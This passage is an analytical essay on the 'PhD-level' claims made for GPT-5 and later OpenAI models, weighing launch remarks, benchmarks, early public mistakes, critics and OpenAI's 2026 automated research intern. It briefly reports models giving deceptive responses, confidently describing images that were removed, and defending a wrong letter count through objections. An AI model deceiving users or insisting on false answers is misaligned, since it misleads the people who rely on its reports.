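At a press briefing the day before the launch, Altman said GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD level expert in any topic," as quoted in Goldman's *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (2025). On the launch livestream he called it "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand," according to Smith (2025). Fox Business' *OpenAI GPT‑5 is here* (2025) reports that he compared it to "a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket," but doesn't say where he made the comparison.

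The briefing version is the easiest to defend, because Altman was only describing an impression. That impression is still weak evidence about "any topic," because outside the fields he knows well, he would have as much trouble as anyone telling an expert from a fluent bluffer. The livestream version is a statement of fact, and supporting it would take evidence from every field.

He also revised the school comparison.

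| Model | Murati, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | toddler | high school student |
| GPT-4 | smart high-schooler | college student |
| Next generation (for Altman, GPT-5) | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD-level expert in anything |

Altman placed GPT-3 more than a decade of schooling higher than Murati had, though the model was the same. He did describe it as erratic, saying in the briefing, "Maybe you get a right answer, maybe you'll get something crazy," as The Journal reports. He claimed more for the new product than Murati had, but he also made progress look slower, probably without meaning to, because his comparison starts with a high school student and hers starts with a toddler.

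Elon Musk made a PhD-level claim covering every subject before Altman did. In July he said that the latest version of Grok, his company's chatbot, was "better than PhD level in everything," according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Altman's phrase, "PhD-level expert in anything," was more modest, but neither would help a customer choose between the two products.

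Altman called GPT-5 a "significant step" toward AGI but did not claim that it was AGI. The Journal reports that he considered the model "generally intelligent" but thought it lacked something important, since it doesn't keep learning while people use it.

### What OpenAI put in writing

OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), is more careful than Altman was on stage. It promises "expert-level intelligence" and uses the PhD comparison once, to describe the tone of a conversation. In a passage about making the model flatter users less and use fewer emojis, it says that using GPT-5 should feel "more like chatting with a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence."

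News coverage didn't always distinguish the livestream from the written announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) reported that OpenAI's announcement touted GPT-5 as advanced enough to turn ChatGPT into a PhD-level expert. That description is much closer to the livestream than to the written announcement.

Most of the evidence in the announcement came from exams and other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high school students, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. It also did better than o1 on GPQA Diamond. It scored 46.2% on the hardest part of HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations that OpenAI scores against criteria written by doctors.

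One internal test came closer to measuring expertise. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering, and reported that with reasoning switched on it was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases." If OpenAI compared GPT-5 with one expert at a time, this result would put it close to the experts' level on average. Two equally good lawyers drafting the same contracts should each match or beat the other about half the time, or somewhat more often if there are many ties.

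But an average can't support a claim about "anything." A model could reach 50% by beating nearly all the salespeople and hardly any of the engineers, and OpenAI gave no results by occupation in the text. The test also left out hundreds of occupations. Few people in sales or logistics have a doctorate, so the result is weak evidence of how the model compares with PhDs. OpenAI ran the test at a high reasoning setting, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test because the benchmark was internal.

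The announcement also limits Altman's claim about "any area you need," which surely includes medicine. OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional."

OpenAI's figures show that GPT-5 is more reliable than the company's earlier models. With web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, its earlier reasoning model o3 still confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations typical of real use, OpenAI classed 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses as deceptive, down from 4.8% for o3. That is still about one response in 48, which would be a worrying rate for a human expert.

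### The first days

People began posting GPT-5's mistakes within hours. The sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many b's are in "blueberry." It gave the wrong number and defended it through several objections. Healy (2025) added that, in fairness, he had met PhDs with "this level of commitment to their particular blueberry." Sherwood News reproduces a post by another user, who asked which American states have an R in their names and got a list that included Indiana and Illinois.

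The Register, a technology news site, asked GPT-5 for a map of the United States with every state labelled. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* quotes the site's report that the states had the right shapes but many of the names were misspelled or invented, with Oregon appearing as "Onegon." The map would have been useless to a customer who asked for one, though a drawing is a poor test of what a model knows about geography.

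Part of the trouble came from the design of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, where a fast model answered most questions, a slower one reasoned through the harder ones, and a program called a router chose between them. On 8 August Altman wrote that "the autoswitcher broke" for much of the previous day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. He also promised to show users which model was answering and to make it easier to switch on reasoning by hand (full post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

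The explanation is plausible, and the timing fits Healy's test, which he ran on launch day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) adds that the fast model didn't appear to be nearly as big an improvement as the reasoning one. If so, Altman's description fitted only part of GPT-5, even with the router working. The high scores came mostly from the slower reasoning model, which many everyday questions would never reach.

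OpenAI had also shown incorrect performance charts on the livestream. Altman blamed tired staff working late, according to VentureBeat, and said the charts in the written announcement were accurate.

### Critics and defenders of the label

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing." She argued that companies had a reason to keep up the hype because AI systems had not been very profitable. That incentive explains why a company would exaggerate but doesn't show that it did. She also said that AI systems could only mimic human reasoning. The BBC's Marc Cieslak, who had used GPT-5 before its release, called it "more like an evolution than revolution." That fairly describes what an ordinary user would notice, though someone typing everyday requests might not see much difference between a good model and an excellent one.

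Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, took GPT-5's reception as proof that making models bigger would not alone lead to AGI. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, replied that "our scaling laws still hold," according to Axios. A bad first week was not strong evidence either way, and later models improved quickly.

The most prominent objection to the label itself came from Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate and the head of Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor. In September 2025, an interviewer at a summit run by the *All-In* podcast asked him what still stood in the way of AGI. Of the claim that AI had reached PhD level, he said, "I think that's nonsense." The article that quotes him, Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, has a headline accusing OpenAI of lying, but Hassabis did not make that accusation in the quoted remark.

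Hassabis pointed out that current systems can't keep learning, and he put AGI five to ten years away, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*. He had an interest in playing down a rival's product. But Altman had admitted the same gap a month earlier, so they disagreed mainly about whether a system with that gap should be called "PhD-level". Hassabis has the stronger argument because students improve over the years, as Tao said when he apologised for his graduate-student remark.

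The best defence of Altman is that GPT-5 was a generous upgrade for ChatGPT users, although that doesn't make it an expert in anything. It replaced GPT-4o as the default model, even for free users, at a time when 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by Altman's count. GPT-4o scored about 51% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5 scored about 86%. Simon Willison, a developer who had early access, called it "my new favorite model," Bloomberg reports. For someone who had never paid for a reasoning model, the improvement could be very large, although free users were switched to a smaller version once they reached a usage limit, and some waited days for full reasoning.

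### Easy questions in 2026

Google researchers have since built a benchmark from familiar mistakes like the blueberry one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by new models, then wrote fresh questions of the same kind. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

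The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models of late 2026 answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their failures came more from inconsistency than from lack of ability. Reading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

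In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the consistency measure, with 92.4%. That means it made at least one mistake in about ten of the 136 families. These figures don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because an original question was included only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong. They do show that a model far better than GPT-5 at research mathematics can still occasionally miscount mugs. People expect an expert to get easy questions right every time, which is why a single wrong answer about "blueberry" did so much damage to the "PhD-level expert in anything" claim.

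### From a degree to a job

In October 2025, less than three months after the GPT-5 launch, Altman began describing OpenAI's aims in terms of jobs an AI could do. Asked on a livestream when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that OpenAI would rather aim for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He also announced on the livestream a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote the next day in a post summarizing the livestream, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025).

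"Intern" is a harder label for a model to live up to than "PhD-level expert in anything," even though it sounds more modest. A model can be called PhD-level for answering questions that each take a few minutes and have known answers. An intern has to work on something for days, notice when it goes wrong and hand over a result that other people can use. Exam scores don't show how long a task the system can finish or how much help it needs along the way. Murati had already raised the question of help when she compared models to interns.

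Altman also gave a date, as Murati had, but this time OpenAI went on to define what it was predicting.

By July 2026 some OpenAI researchers thought they were close to that goal. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then its latest model, over a human research intern. He was speaking at a conference where young people with AI PhDs were queuing to talk to OpenAI's recruiters, and the interns he had in mind may well have included some of them.

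### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes a more cautious version: "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era."

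Journalists differed over whether OpenAI or Brockman alone was claiming that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed the claim to the company. Android Authority reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI and that the view was Brockman's own. Brockman's quoted words fit Android Authority's account better.

He based the claim largely on Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and working with ordinary software. Franzen reports that on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of such tasks, Astra succeeded 72.6% of the time and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor succeeded 65.7% of the time and took about 75 minutes. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 66% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a more elaborate set of tools, compared with 7.8%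 for its predecessor.

Those are large gains, but OpenAI's definition of AGI concerns "most economically valuable work," and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch results left out one of the company's benchmarks of economic work. A result on economic work, like the comparison across 40 occupations that OpenAI published for GPT-5, would have been the most relevant evidence for Brockman's claim.

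Brockman made no comparison with PhDs in the remarks that these outlets quote. OpenAI's post on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, calls the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world," which compares it with other models instead of people. The company's leaders seem to have largely stopped saying "PhD-level," but OpenAI hasn't announced or explained a change. Given Astra's results on unpublished physics calculations, the label may by then have become too weak for some purposes.

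### The research intern

Three days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post doesn't use the word "PhD" and discusses progress in terms of "RSI," or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2026) wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI."

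OpenAI says it met the goal "according to our measurements," but it gives no pass mark, so outsiders can't check the result. It reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, since interns need help too. But those tasks are much shorter than the few days it mentions, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

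The post also reports that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of agent running time, for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. OpenAI warns that its measures of activity are hard to interpret and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them.

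The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $12,600 over 21 working days. One researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 a day. At that rate it takes three days to pass $20,000, the monthly price that investors had reportedly heard for a PhD-level research agent in 2025. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower, but it evidently finds agents worth a great deal of computing power that it could have used for something else.

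OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward the automated researcher due in March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. So far, setting research questions is the part of the job OpenAI's staff hand over least. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, and people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.
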